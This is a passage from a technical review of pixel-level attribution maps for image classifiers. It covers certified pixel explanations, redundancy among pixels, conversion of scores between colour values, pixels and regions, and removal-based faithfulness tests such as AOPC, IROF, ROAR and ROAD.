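Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, compared removal at several sizes and found that the smallest patches traced the outlines of objects very clearly. Part of that clarity may come from how they removed pixels, which was to replace each one with values predicted from the small patch around it. In the middle of an animal's smooth grey flank, the prediction is nearly right, so the replacement hardly changes the image. At the edge of the flank, the pixel is harder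 to predict, so the replacement changes the image more. They acknowledge that a pixel gets a high score only if it both matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A crisp outline is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the classifier relies on the outline.

The network's architecture can also add detail. Many convolutional networks shrink the image by moving a small window across it two pixels at a time. A window three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each enter two windows, while pixels 4 and 6 enter only one. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) averaged the positive parts of gradients over many images and found the resulting checkerboard pattern in ResNets and related networks, with large differences in sensitivity between adjacent pixels. When they enlarged the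 windows to even sizes and briefly retrained the networks, the checkerboard disappeared but accuracy on ordinary classification fell somewhat, so the pattern may be useful to the network.

This speckle in a gradient map is accurate, because the network is less sensitive to some locations than to their neighbours. But a reader may mistake it for texture in the picture. If the photograph moved one pixel to the left, a whisker that had fallen on sensitive locations could fall on insensitive ones.

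### Guarantees for individual pixels

Recent work provides mathematical guarantees for single pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its attribution map without changing the prediction. Earlier guarantees bounded the similarity of two whole maps, so they didn't establish which pixels a reader can trust.

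Their procedure first simplifies the map to a yes-or-no label for each pixel, depending on whether the pixel is among the top *K* per cent. It then adds random noise to the image 100 times, recomputes the map each time and counts how often each pixel gets each label. If the probability of one label exceeds a threshold τ, the pixel receives a certificate for that label. Otherwise the procedure abstains. A theorem from earlier work on segmentation guarantees that the certified label stays the same for every change to the image whose Euclidean length is below

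$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius *R* is about 0.10. Since the procedure estimates the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The certificate covers only the stability of a pixel's rank, so a pixel can be certified without mattering to the classifier. A useless method that always ranked the centre of the image highest would receive a certificate for every pixel. Anani and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, which covered 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, applied to the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18, both produced nearly constant grid patterns. Many pixels in these maps were certified, but the maps located the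 right object no better than chance. The study therefore also reports localisation and a removal test.

At the input layer, most of the gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels. RISE and LRP did best overall. RISE's result is weaker support for the single pixel as a unit than it seems, because its usual implementation draws random masks on a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges them, so neighbouring pixels receive similar scores and tend to keep or lose their rank together. All the methods were also more stable at the last layer, where the maps are coarse before they are enlarged. LRP's result is more interesting because it combined stability with fine detail.

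The radius is small compared with the change made by removing a pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 confined to one pixel can shift each of its three values by only about 0.06, or 15 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Turning the pixel grey will often change them by more.

### When neighbours can replace each other

All the reasons so far concern how to divide the image. Another objection is that one pixel's effect may be the wrong thing to measure, because its neighbours often carry much the same information. Two adjacent pixels, *a* and *b*, and two possible rules for the class score illustrate this objection.

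| Rule for the score | Both present | Only *a* removed | Only *b* removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either pixel is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, each single-pixel effect is 0, but removing both pixels eliminates the entire score. Under the second, each single-pixel effect is 1, so the two effects add up to twice the score. Single-pixel effects therefore understate the importance of pixels that can replace each other and overstate the importance of pixels that contribute only together.

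*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) adds a third input to the first rule. The classifier outputs the largest of three numbers, here 1, 1 and 0. Removing any one leaves the output at 1, so all three get a score of zero. The test cannot distinguish the two inputs that support the answer from the one that does not.

They also looked for the effect in a photograph of two zebras, using five networks from AlexNet to DenseNet. Cutting out a zebra's head or part of a body changed the probability of "zebra" by less than 0.01 in every case, and filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion. They repeated the test with logits, in case the softmax was hiding changes, and at least the Inception and ResNet models were still insensitive. This is only one picture and the networks are old, but the removed regions were far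 larger than a pixel, so using patches reduces the problem of redundancy without solving it.

Redundancy might even reverse a ranking. In a photograph of a tiger, a removal method marked both the tiger and the grass as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger hardly mattered because the rest was enough, while removing grass caused a small drop.

Gu and Tresp's remedy is to show the classifier one feature at a time. If a feature alone produces the full score, the other features get no credit from that comparison, and if it produces less, they share the shortfall equally. For the inputs 1, 1 and 0, where either 1 is enough for the full score, the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as desired. But the method fails in the opposite case, where the first two inputs must both be present. No input alone raises the score, so each comparison has a shortfall of 1 and all three inputs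 get an attribution of 1, including the irrelevant one. The method also uses square patches, enlarged to the full input size, instead of pixels, because a classifier cannot recognise anything in a single pixel.

It is harder to say how redundant real photographs are. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) illustrate in *Sampling Matters in Explanations* that people can still recognise objects after 80% of the pixels are randomly removed. They also measured gradients in a ResNet-50 while setting random pixels to zero, and the average gradient was largest when 60% to 80% of the pixels were missing. That fits the idea that a pixel matters more when fewer neighbours can stand in for it. The larger gradients could also have other causes, such as how strange the speckled images look, and Luo and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

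### How much one pixel can matter

Pihlgren and Främling write that changing individual pixels is unlikely to affect a prediction much, because the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels. They give this as a reason for using segments but do not test it.

Zintgraf and colleagues expected the same, and their results surprised them. Using AlexNet, a 2012 network, they removed all three colour values of one pixel at a time and found that the prediction did respond, most of all to certain sensitive pixels. The revised version, *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017), repeats the finding and calls the effect measurable. Both versions add that the signs are difficult to interpret at this size, and recommend larger windows for seeing which parts of an image count for or against a class.

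The two positions are compatible, because a measurable effect can be very small. These experiments usually score a pixel by the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), for a class probability *p*. A fall in *p* from 0.9999 to 0.9998 halves the odds, as does a fall from 0.5 to 0.33, so both count as one bit. A confident classifier can therefore appear sensitive to a pixel that has no practical influence on its answer. Small effects can still be useful for ranking pixels, provided that they reflect the picture and not just the classifier's response to an out-of-place dot. Results from AlexNet may not carry over to current networks.

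In a one-pixel attack, the attacker searches over locations and colours for a change to a single pixel that makes the classifier give another label. The new colour may add evidence for the wrong class, so a successful attack does not show that the original pixel contributed much to the correct class.

### No effect alone and no information used

It is easy to read a blank area in a pixel map as a part of the image that the classifier ignored. That reading runs together two claims. In the notation of the Shapley formula, with pixels as the features, pixel *i* has no effect alone if

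$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=0.$$

The classifier uses no information from pixel *i*, at least as far as removal can show, only if

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)\quad\text{for every } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}.$$

The first claim is about a single comparison, made with all the other pixels in place, while the second is about every possible combination of the other pixels. When either of two neighbouring pixels is enough to produce the score, the first claim is true of each pixel and the second is false.

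A zero on a map of single-pixel effects supports only the claim that changing that pixel alone would not change the classifier's score. A zero on a gradient map supports a narrower claim, that a very small change in the pixel's colour would not change the score. A Shapley value takes all combinations of pixels into account, but it can be zero because a pixel raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others. If a few pixels are enough for a confident prediction, that does not show that the classifier ignores most of the photograph, since a different few might also be enough.

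A nonzero score is more conclusive than a zero. If removing one pixel changes the class score, the second condition is false for that replacement colour, because one exception refutes it. To make a zero equally informative, an evaluator would have to remove the pixel repeatedly, each time with a different set of its neighbours already missing.

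## Moving scores between colour values, pixels and regions

Gradient methods score colour values and Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid, but many tests remove single pixels, so evaluators have to convert many attribution maps before testing them. The conversion is simple arithmetic on existing scores and needs no forward passes, but it can change which pixels rank highest and sometimes which method looks best.

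### From colour values to pixels

Suppose a method gives the red, green and blue values of pixel A the scores +3, −3 and 0. The table compares A with two other pixels under six rules used in practice.

| Rule | A: +3, −3, 0 | B: +1, +1, +1 | C: −1, −2, −2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 3 | −5 | B, A, C |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | −1.7 | B, A, C |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 3 | 5 | C, B, A |
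| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 | 5 | A, C, B |
| Largest magnitude | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Euclidean norm | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3 | A, C, B |

The sum and the mean always rank pixels in the same order, because every pixel has three colour values. Pixel A ranks last by the absolute value of the sum but first by the largest magnitude or the norm.

Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude. Gevaert and colleagues mention that rule as an option but use the mean. *Feature salience* (2026), which measures how much importance attribution methods give to watermarks, adds the absolute values, and *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) adds the signed values. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) also adds the signed values, then ranks pixels by the magnitude of the sum.

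Which rule makes sense depends on what the scores mean. MambaLIFT explains VMamba, a network that scans the image in four directions. It gives each colour value a share of the difference between the class logits for the image and for a reference image. Pixel A's shares cancel, so by this accounting the whole pixel contributed nothing. Adding the three shares at every pixel also keeps the map's total equal to the logit difference, while taking the largest magnitude would not.

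If A's scores are instead gradients, their sum is the rate at which the class score changes when all three colour values rise together. That rate is zero here, but making the pixel redder and less green would raise the class score quickly, so a zero sum is poor evidence that the classifier is insensitive to the pixel's colour. The largest magnitude among the three derivatives is the fastest rate from changing one colour value, and their Euclidean norm is the fastest rate for a small colour change in any direction.

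The order of removal also depends on how a test treats signs. Pixel C counts against the class, so removing it should raise the class score. Kakati and Puhan's rule would still remove C first, because it is one of the pixels with the strongest influence in either direction. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also uses absolute values in its pixel-removal test, whereas *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* removes features in order of signed score. Both methods can be described as removing the most relevant features first, but a strongly negative pixel can be among the first removed under one and among the last under the other.

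The same choice arises inside a network, where each location usually holds many more than three numbers. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes summing them as a vote among channels and proposes norms as an alternative. A norm discards the sign, so one remedy in the paper is to set negative entries to zero first, which makes the map more specific to the class. For pixel A, this leaves only the +3.

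*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus on how to combine a pixel's colour-value scores into one score, and tried ten rules. The network it tests answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. A good map should concentrate its scores on the sphere. The paper reports the rule that did best for each method and each measure of success.

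This makes every method look better, but someone without object outlines could not know which rule to pick. It also helps methods whose results vary a lot between rules. Grad-CAM did not need a rule because its map already has one non-negative score per location, but the researchers did try three different layers for it.

### From pixels to regions

Regions differ in size, so the sum and the mean of their pixel scores can rank them differently. For example, if one segment has 10 pixels that score 0.5 each and another has 1,000 pixels that score 0.01 each, the sums are 5 and 10, which makes the large segment twice as important. The means are 0.5 and 0.01, which makes the small one fifty times as important.

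For a method with completeness, such as integrated gradients, the segment sums add up to the full change in the class score. In the example, the sums total 15, while the means total 0.51, which has no interpretation. But a large segment can get a high sum from many tiny scores, including noise that happens to be positive on average, and taking the mean removes that advantage. If the pixel scores are additive, the sum predicts how much the class score would fall if the whole segment were removed, and the mean predicts the average fall per pixel removed.

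Using the mean makes sense in *Feature salience* because a small watermark's raw share of the importance can look negligible. The paper divides the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image, so a watermark that covers 1% of the picture and receives 2% of the importance gets a ratio of 2. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also averages within regions before ranking them. It draws one set of superpixels from the average edges of all the test images, so that it can compare the same region across images. *Playing the network backward* instead adds the scores within squares of 39 by 39 pixels, but the mean would give the same order because the squares are of equal size.

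Even "average" can be ambiguous. Gevaert and colleagues describe a segment's score as the average over its inputs, which they need for segment-based tests such as Seg-Sensitivity-*n*. Their formula is

$$e_S=\frac{\lVert e\odot S\rVert_1}{\lVert S\rVert_1},$$

where *e* is the attribution map and *S* equals 1 inside the segment and 0 elsewhere. Read literally, the norm in the numerator adds absolute values. A segment with 500 inputs at +1 and 500 at −1 would then score 1, although its ordinary average is 0. The notation may simply be loose, but anyone repeating the test would have to check the code.

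Neither rule recovers the score a region would get as a single feature. For example, if two neighbouring pixels can replace each other, each has an effect of 0 on its own, so both rules give the pair a score of 0 even though the pair matters.

### From regions back to pixels

A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map has one number for every 32 by 32 block of a 224 by 224 image. Copying that number to every pixel in the block would give 1,024 pixels the same score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* instead uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest cells and gives closer ones more weight. If two neighbouring cells score 4 and 8, the scores between their centres rise by 0.125 per pixel.

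Interpolation breaks most of the ties, but the order it gives the pixels comes from the formula, not from any measurement of the classifier. Some ties remain because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and pixels surrounded by zero cells stay at zero after interpolation. CLEVR-XAI reports that some of its Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere and discards those cases.

Superpixel maps usually leave the pixels within a region tied, since every pixel takes the score of its region. A map with 49 regions has at most 49 different scores for 50,176 pixels. A test that removes pixels in order of importance requires a complete order, so the software has to break the ties, perhaps by position in the array or at random.

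That arbitrary order can affect the result. Suppose 1,000 pixels tie, the class score depends equally on 50 of them, and the test removes 100 per step. The score drops by the full amount at the first step if those 50 come first, but doesn't change until the tenth step if they come last, even though the map is the same. The classifier may also respond differently to the solid strip left by removing pixels row by row than to the speckle left by removing them at random.

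The number of pixels removed per step can add to the problem. The pixel-removal test in *Playing the network backward* removes 1,568 pixels at a time, so on a map with one score per 16 by 16 patch, the first step would remove six whole patches and 32 pixels of a seventh.

An evaluator can avoid this by removing each tied group in one step, though that turns the pixel test into a region test. Averaging over several random orders keeps the test at pixel level but takes more forward passes.

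In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) deal with ties in the map itself. Their method, WaFR, fits a regression that pushes weak patch scores to exactly zero, so many of its 256 patches can tie. It then adds a second score, the difference in average class probability between random masks that keep a patch and those that remove it. Both scores are scaled to a largest magnitude of 1, and the second is given a weight of 0.15. Besides separating ties, the second score can move two patches relative to each other by as much as 0.3, which can reverse the order of patches whose first scores were close.

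Ties also matter in tests that use only the highest-scoring pixel. The pointing game checks whether that pixel lies on the object. When several pixels tie for the highest score, *Playing the network backward* counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. A map with the same score everywhere would therefore succeed on every image that contains the object.

### What happens when maps become superpixel maps

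Two studies from 2024 took finished pixel maps and averaged them over superpixels. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, wanted maps that depend less on chance differences in training. Two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset can produce quite different gradient maps for the same photograph. They gave every pixel the mean gradient of its superpixel, which made such maps more similar.

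They also prove that averaging within fixed groups never increases the distance between the trained network's map and the map of an ideal network, provided that one averages both. The squared distance falls by

$$\sum_S |S|\,\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_S),$$

where Δ_S is the difference between the two maps inside group *S*. Averaging discards exactly this variation. But the theorem also covers a single group containing the whole image, which would leave a uniform map with no information about location, so greater stability does not by itself make a map more useful. In their ImageNet experiments, 1,000 to 2,000 groups worked well, and very large superpixels damaged both stability and faithfulness.

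They ran deletion and insertion tests on 200 ImageNet images. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a lower class probability is better. Insertion adds those pixels first to a blank image, and a higher probability is better. Superpixels improved insertion scores for three of four gradient methods, including plain gradients, whose score rose from 54.2% to 62.9%. Deletion scores barely changed for two methods, improved slightly for a third, and worsened from 11.3% to 13.4% for integrated gradients.

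Among the controls, random groups of pixels worsened insertion and deletion for every method. Square patches also improved insertion for three methods, but worsened deletion for all four. Part of the gain on insertion may therefore come from showing the classifier solid, recognisable pieces of the picture rather than from a better estimate of which pixels matter.

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, found much larger changes. They removed the least relevant pixels first, so a map did better if the class score stayed high. On 1,000 small photographs, LRP scored 25.1% with its original maps and 69.3% after averaging over SLIC superpixels, which group pixels by colour and position. Integrated gradients fell from 47.7% to 42.1%. The averaging reversed the order of the two methods without adding any information about the classifier.

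Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the test itself is doubtful, and they do not treat the higher scores as proof of better explanations. They searched for the order of superpixels that would maximise the result, and for one photograph that order removed the bird first. The network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole. In their localisation results, which used a different set of bird photographs, averaging over SLIC superpixels lowered LRP's agreement with bounding boxes by 8.1 points.

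### Patch maps from vision transformers

Removal-based methods for vision transformers usually score the patches the network cuts the picture into, then enlarge the patch map to pixel size. *Learn to Rank* argues that this makes the maps spatially imprecise. It proposes AHA, which trains a second network to output a score for every pixel. The table compares AHA with two patch-based methods on ImageNet: TIS, which removes patches and observes the output, and MDA, which searches for the patch order that scores best on deletion and insertion.

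| Method | Unit | Deletion, 16-pixel patches | Insertion, 16-pixel patches | Deletion, 32-pixel patches | Insertion, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | Pixel | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0.565 |
| TIS | Patch | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.609 |
| MDA | Patch | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.197 | 0.594 |

The pixel map does best on deletion, and its lead grows when the classifier uses larger patches, as one would expect if removals are wasted on unimportant pixels when the map is coarse. It has no such advantage on insertion. Similarly, in the paper's experiment with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's coarse map was far behind AHA on deletion but ahead on insertion, at 0.627 against 0.591. Together with Gong and colleagues' results, this suggests that large connected regions hurt a map's score less when a test adds pixels than when it removes them.

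AHA's training makes it harder to credit its results to the finer unit alone. Like MDA, AHA optimises the two scores used in the comparison, whereas TIS does not. AHA also learns by ranking square regions between 8 and 32 pixels wide, partly because training on single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier that have little to do with the picture. The squares shift position during training, so the map can become finer than any one grid, but no training comparison isolates a pixel. A cleaner way to test resolution would be to average AHA's finished map over the classifier's patches and run deletion and insertion again, with everything else unchanged.

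## Removing pixels in order of importance

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order in which an attribution map ranks features. A map that gives four features the scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, because the evaluator removes the same features in the same sequence. The tests measure how the class score changes along that sequence.

### From a ranking to an area

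The evaluator sorts the features by attribution score, removes the top one, runs the classifier and records the class score. The next feature then goes too, while the first stays removed, and so on for *L* steps. If *x*⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a measure introduced by Samek and colleagues, is the average drop in the class score:

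$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr].$$

Suppose an image has three features and a class probability of 0.9. Removing the features in one map's order lowers the probability to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The drops from the original probability, starting before any removal, are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and their mean is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), 0.425. Another map's order lowers the probability to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, for an AOPC of 0.325. Both curves end at 0.1 because every feature has been removed by then. Evaluators average the AOPC over many images.

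In MoRF order, the evaluator removes the most relevant features first, and a larger AOPC is better. In LeRF order, the evaluator removes the least relevant features first, and the class score should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. A map can score well in one order and badly in the other, for example if it ranks a few decisive pixels at the top but the rest almost at random.

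The deletion score is the area under the MoRF curve, which is the average class score as pixels are removed. Over the same steps, it equals the intact image's class score minus the AOPC. The two measures therefore rank the maps of one classifier identically. They can rank maps from different classifiers differently, because a class score that starts at 0.99 can drop further than one that starts at 0.6.

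Insertion restores the highest-ranked features first to a blank or blurred image. An image with only the top 100 pixels restored also appears near the end of LeRF removal, but never in MoRF deletion, so insertion is not MoRF deletion in reverse, though it is easy to mistake for it. If the replacement values match, insertion goes through exactly the same images as LeRF removal in the opposite order. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state this as an identity between the areas under the two curves. They call the LeRF curve "deletion" and describe it as removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula keeps the highest-ranked features.

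Deletion and insertion usually use different replacement values. Møller and colleagues follow a common convention of setting pixels to zero for deletion and blurring them for insertion. They then subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve to get one score.

### How many pixels to remove at a time

Every point on the curve takes one forward pass. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224 by 224 image takes about 50,000 passes per map, so comparing ten methods on 1,000 images would take about 500 million. Most evaluators therefore remove many pixels per step.

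Covering an image of that size with the 9 by 9 regions that Samek and colleagues removed would take about 620 steps. Masking one patch at a time on a vision transformer's 14 by 14 grid takes 196 steps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses 20 steps on images of 64 by 64 pixels, or about 205 pixels per step. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also uses 20 steps, removing 5% of the patches in each.

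Coarse steps hide the order of pixels within each step. Suppose a class score depends on 50 pixels, which one map ranks 1st to 50th and another ranks 151st to 200th. With 205 pixels per step, the first step removes all 50 under either map, so both maps get the same curve, although the second ranked 150 irrelevant pixels first. On a 224 by 224 image, a step of 5% covers about 2,500 pixels, so most of the fine ordering in a gradient map has no effect on the result.

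If a class probability never rises as pixels are removed, and the evaluator joins the recorded points with straight lines, 20 equal steps give an area under the curve within 0.025 of the exact value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a deletion score of 0.2 from one of 0.5, but not to establish a difference of 0.01 on a single image. Averaging over images helps only if the errors differ from image to image.

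Another way to save passes is to record the class score at randomly chosen points on the curve. Møller and colleagues bound the error of this estimate. For a class score between 0 and 1, *d* features and *n* random points, the probability of missing the exact area by more than *t* is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/d}\right).$$

For a 224 by 224 image, getting within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 730 random points on the curve. Far fewer evenly spaced points appear to be enough, but their guarantee requires a curve that never rises, while the guarantee for random points holds for any curve. Sampling points on the curve also differs from sampling pixels. Each altered image still lacks a whole block of ranked pixels, so none of these passes measures the effect of a single pixel.

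The result also depends on how many patches the test removes. On the breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied at 0.336 when the test removed every patch. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 to Grad-CAM's 0.117. The intervals for these two scores overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real difference, but the shorter test scores only the patches that a reader of the map would notice.

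### Speckles, holes and segments

Removing the same number of pixels can leave very different pictures, depending on which map ranks them. Gradient maps tend to have their highest scores scattered over the image, so removal leaves speckles, while Grad-CAM's highest scores form a solid area, so removal leaves a hole.

Removing scattered pixels disturbs far more of the small windows that a convolutional network processes than removing the same number of pixels in a compact block. If an evaluator removes 10% of the pixels at random, about 61% of all 3 by 3 windows contain at least one removed pixel, compared with about 11% if the removed pixels form a square. When an attribution map's top-ranked pixels are scattered, removing them might therefore lower the class score quickly even if they matter no more than others.

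Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, suspect that this happens with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. On their convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first when they deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean colour. When they filled the gaps with realistic content, either Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first. They give example images as support, but did not compare scattered and solid removals with everything else held equal.

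The choice of replacement can also put scattered maps at a disadvantage. Blurring an isolated pixel barely changes its colour, because its neighbours are intact, while blurring a large solid region destroys most of the detail inside it. Blurring scattered pixels may therefore do too little damage, although turning them black may do too much.

Rieger and Hansen's IROF (2020), short for "iterative removal of features", avoids speckles by removing segments. It divides the image into superpixels, ranks them by their mean attribution score and replaces them one after another with the mean colour. It also divides each recorded probability *p* by the intact image's probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts the same as one from 0.4 to 0.2. For *N* images with *L* segments each, the score is approximately

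$$\mathrm{IROF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{p_n^{(l)}}{p_n^{(0)}}\right].$$

With 100 segments, IROF takes 101 passes per map. Removing neighbouring pixels together also reduces the redundancy problem. However, IROF ignores differences within a segment, so pinpointing a small mark inside a large segment cannot improve a map's score. Removing segments that follow an object's outline also leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and Boubekki and colleagues' network recognised a bird from such a hole.

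### Images unlike the training data

Partly erased photographs are unlike the training data, so a falling class score may reflect the strangeness of the picture and not lost evidence.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this can be by blacking out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and classifying the images with a ResNet-50. The predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that the model was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. They often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

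The fill that replaces removed pixels can make a removal test useless for comparing maps. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet by removing the patches ranked highest by four maps: its own LIME map, LIME maps from a vision transformer and from another ResNet trained from a different random start, and a random map. The ResNet's predictions changed at roughly the same rate with all four. The fill also affected the LIME maps themselves, because LIME removes parts of the image to make them. When the researchers ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the ResNet's maps agreed with each other barely more than random maps did.

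Their remedy is to use vision transformers, which can run on any number of tokens (the lists of numbers that represent patches), so the evaluator can leave some out without painting over the picture. With this form of removal, a small vision transformer kept most of its original predictions even after losing large parts of the image. Removal guided by its own LIME map now changed its predictions faster than removal guided by the other three maps.

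Dropping tokens limits features to whole patches and does not work for ResNets. It may also reveal the shape of the removed region, because each remaining token carries its position, and the network could in principle use those positions to infer which patches are missing.

Jain and colleagues retrained a convolutional network, a ResNet, with half of the patches blacked out at random, which made it much less sensitive to missing patches. But a map that passes the test on the retrained network may not be faithful to the original network, which has different weights.

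A less drastic change of fill can sometimes help considerably. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares several fills against attention masking, which prevents a transformer from using the removed patches. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
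| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

The paper attributes the weak separation under fixed-value fills to strange-looking images and recommends attention masking. Yet filling with the darkest value in each scan, also a fixed fill, separated Grad-CAM from a random order almost as well as attention masking did. The "black" fill was ten standard deviations below the average intensity, outside the range of every test image. The weak separation in that row may therefore be due more to the extreme value than to using a fill. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, so these results need repeating on a more accurate one.

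### Retraining on the altered images

To address the objection about unfamiliar images, Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new classifier on the modified training images and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. Because the new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained information about the class. Several well-known attribution methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

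ROAR, however, tests whether a new classifier can learn the classes from the remaining pixels, whereas an attribution map describes an existing classifier. If a network recognises zebras only by their heads, a faithful map marks the heads. Once ROAR removes the heads, the new network learns to use the stripes and its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores badly.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because each method needs a new classifier at every removal level. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that evaluating one method with ROAR on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds, against 18 seconds for the same removals without retraining. Its further experiments on photographs of food involved training more than 1,000 models.

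### What the shape of the gap reveals

Rong and colleagues found a more fundamental flaw, which is that the positions of the removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose a task has two classes, with the object on the left in one and on the right in the other. A good map marks the object, so the test removes pixels on that side. The retrained classifier can then tell the class from the position of the gap, and its accuracy doesn't fall. In MoRF order, where a larger fall in accuracy means a better score, the map scores badly because it marked the object correctly.

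They express this with mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces one's uncertainty about *B*. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that records which pixels are missing, and *x*′ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The evaluator wants to know the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining colours give about the class once the mask is known. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The last term subtracts the class information the mask would still add for someone who has seen the altered image. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, the mask is easy to read off the image, so the last term is close to zero and nearly all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

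To see how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no colours. With masks from one method, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Leakage affects a map's score in opposite directions in the two removal orders, because high accuracy after removal counts against the map in MoRF order and in its favour in LeRF order. In one study that replaced removed pixels with a fixed fill, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of four variants in MoRF order and first in LeRF order. Across all eight methods in the study, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01.

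Their repair, noisy linear imputation, makes the gaps harder to see. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are both missing, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by how closely they fit the formula.

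With this fill, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rankings rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also stopped making much difference, as rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 in MoRF order and 0.94 in LeRF order, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed fill. Rong and colleagues therefore propose skipping retraining, and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method with ROAD took 33 seconds, less than 1% of the time ROAR took.

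These are large improvements, but they do not show that leakage caused all the earlier disagreement. The new fill hides the mask and makes the images look more natural, so either change could be responsible. Without retraining, the classifier could not have learned what the mask shapes mean, yet the fixed fill still produced a correlation of only 0.01. Unfamiliar images seem a likelier explanation in that case. Agreement between the orders is only indirect evidence of a good test, since the same bias could affect both.

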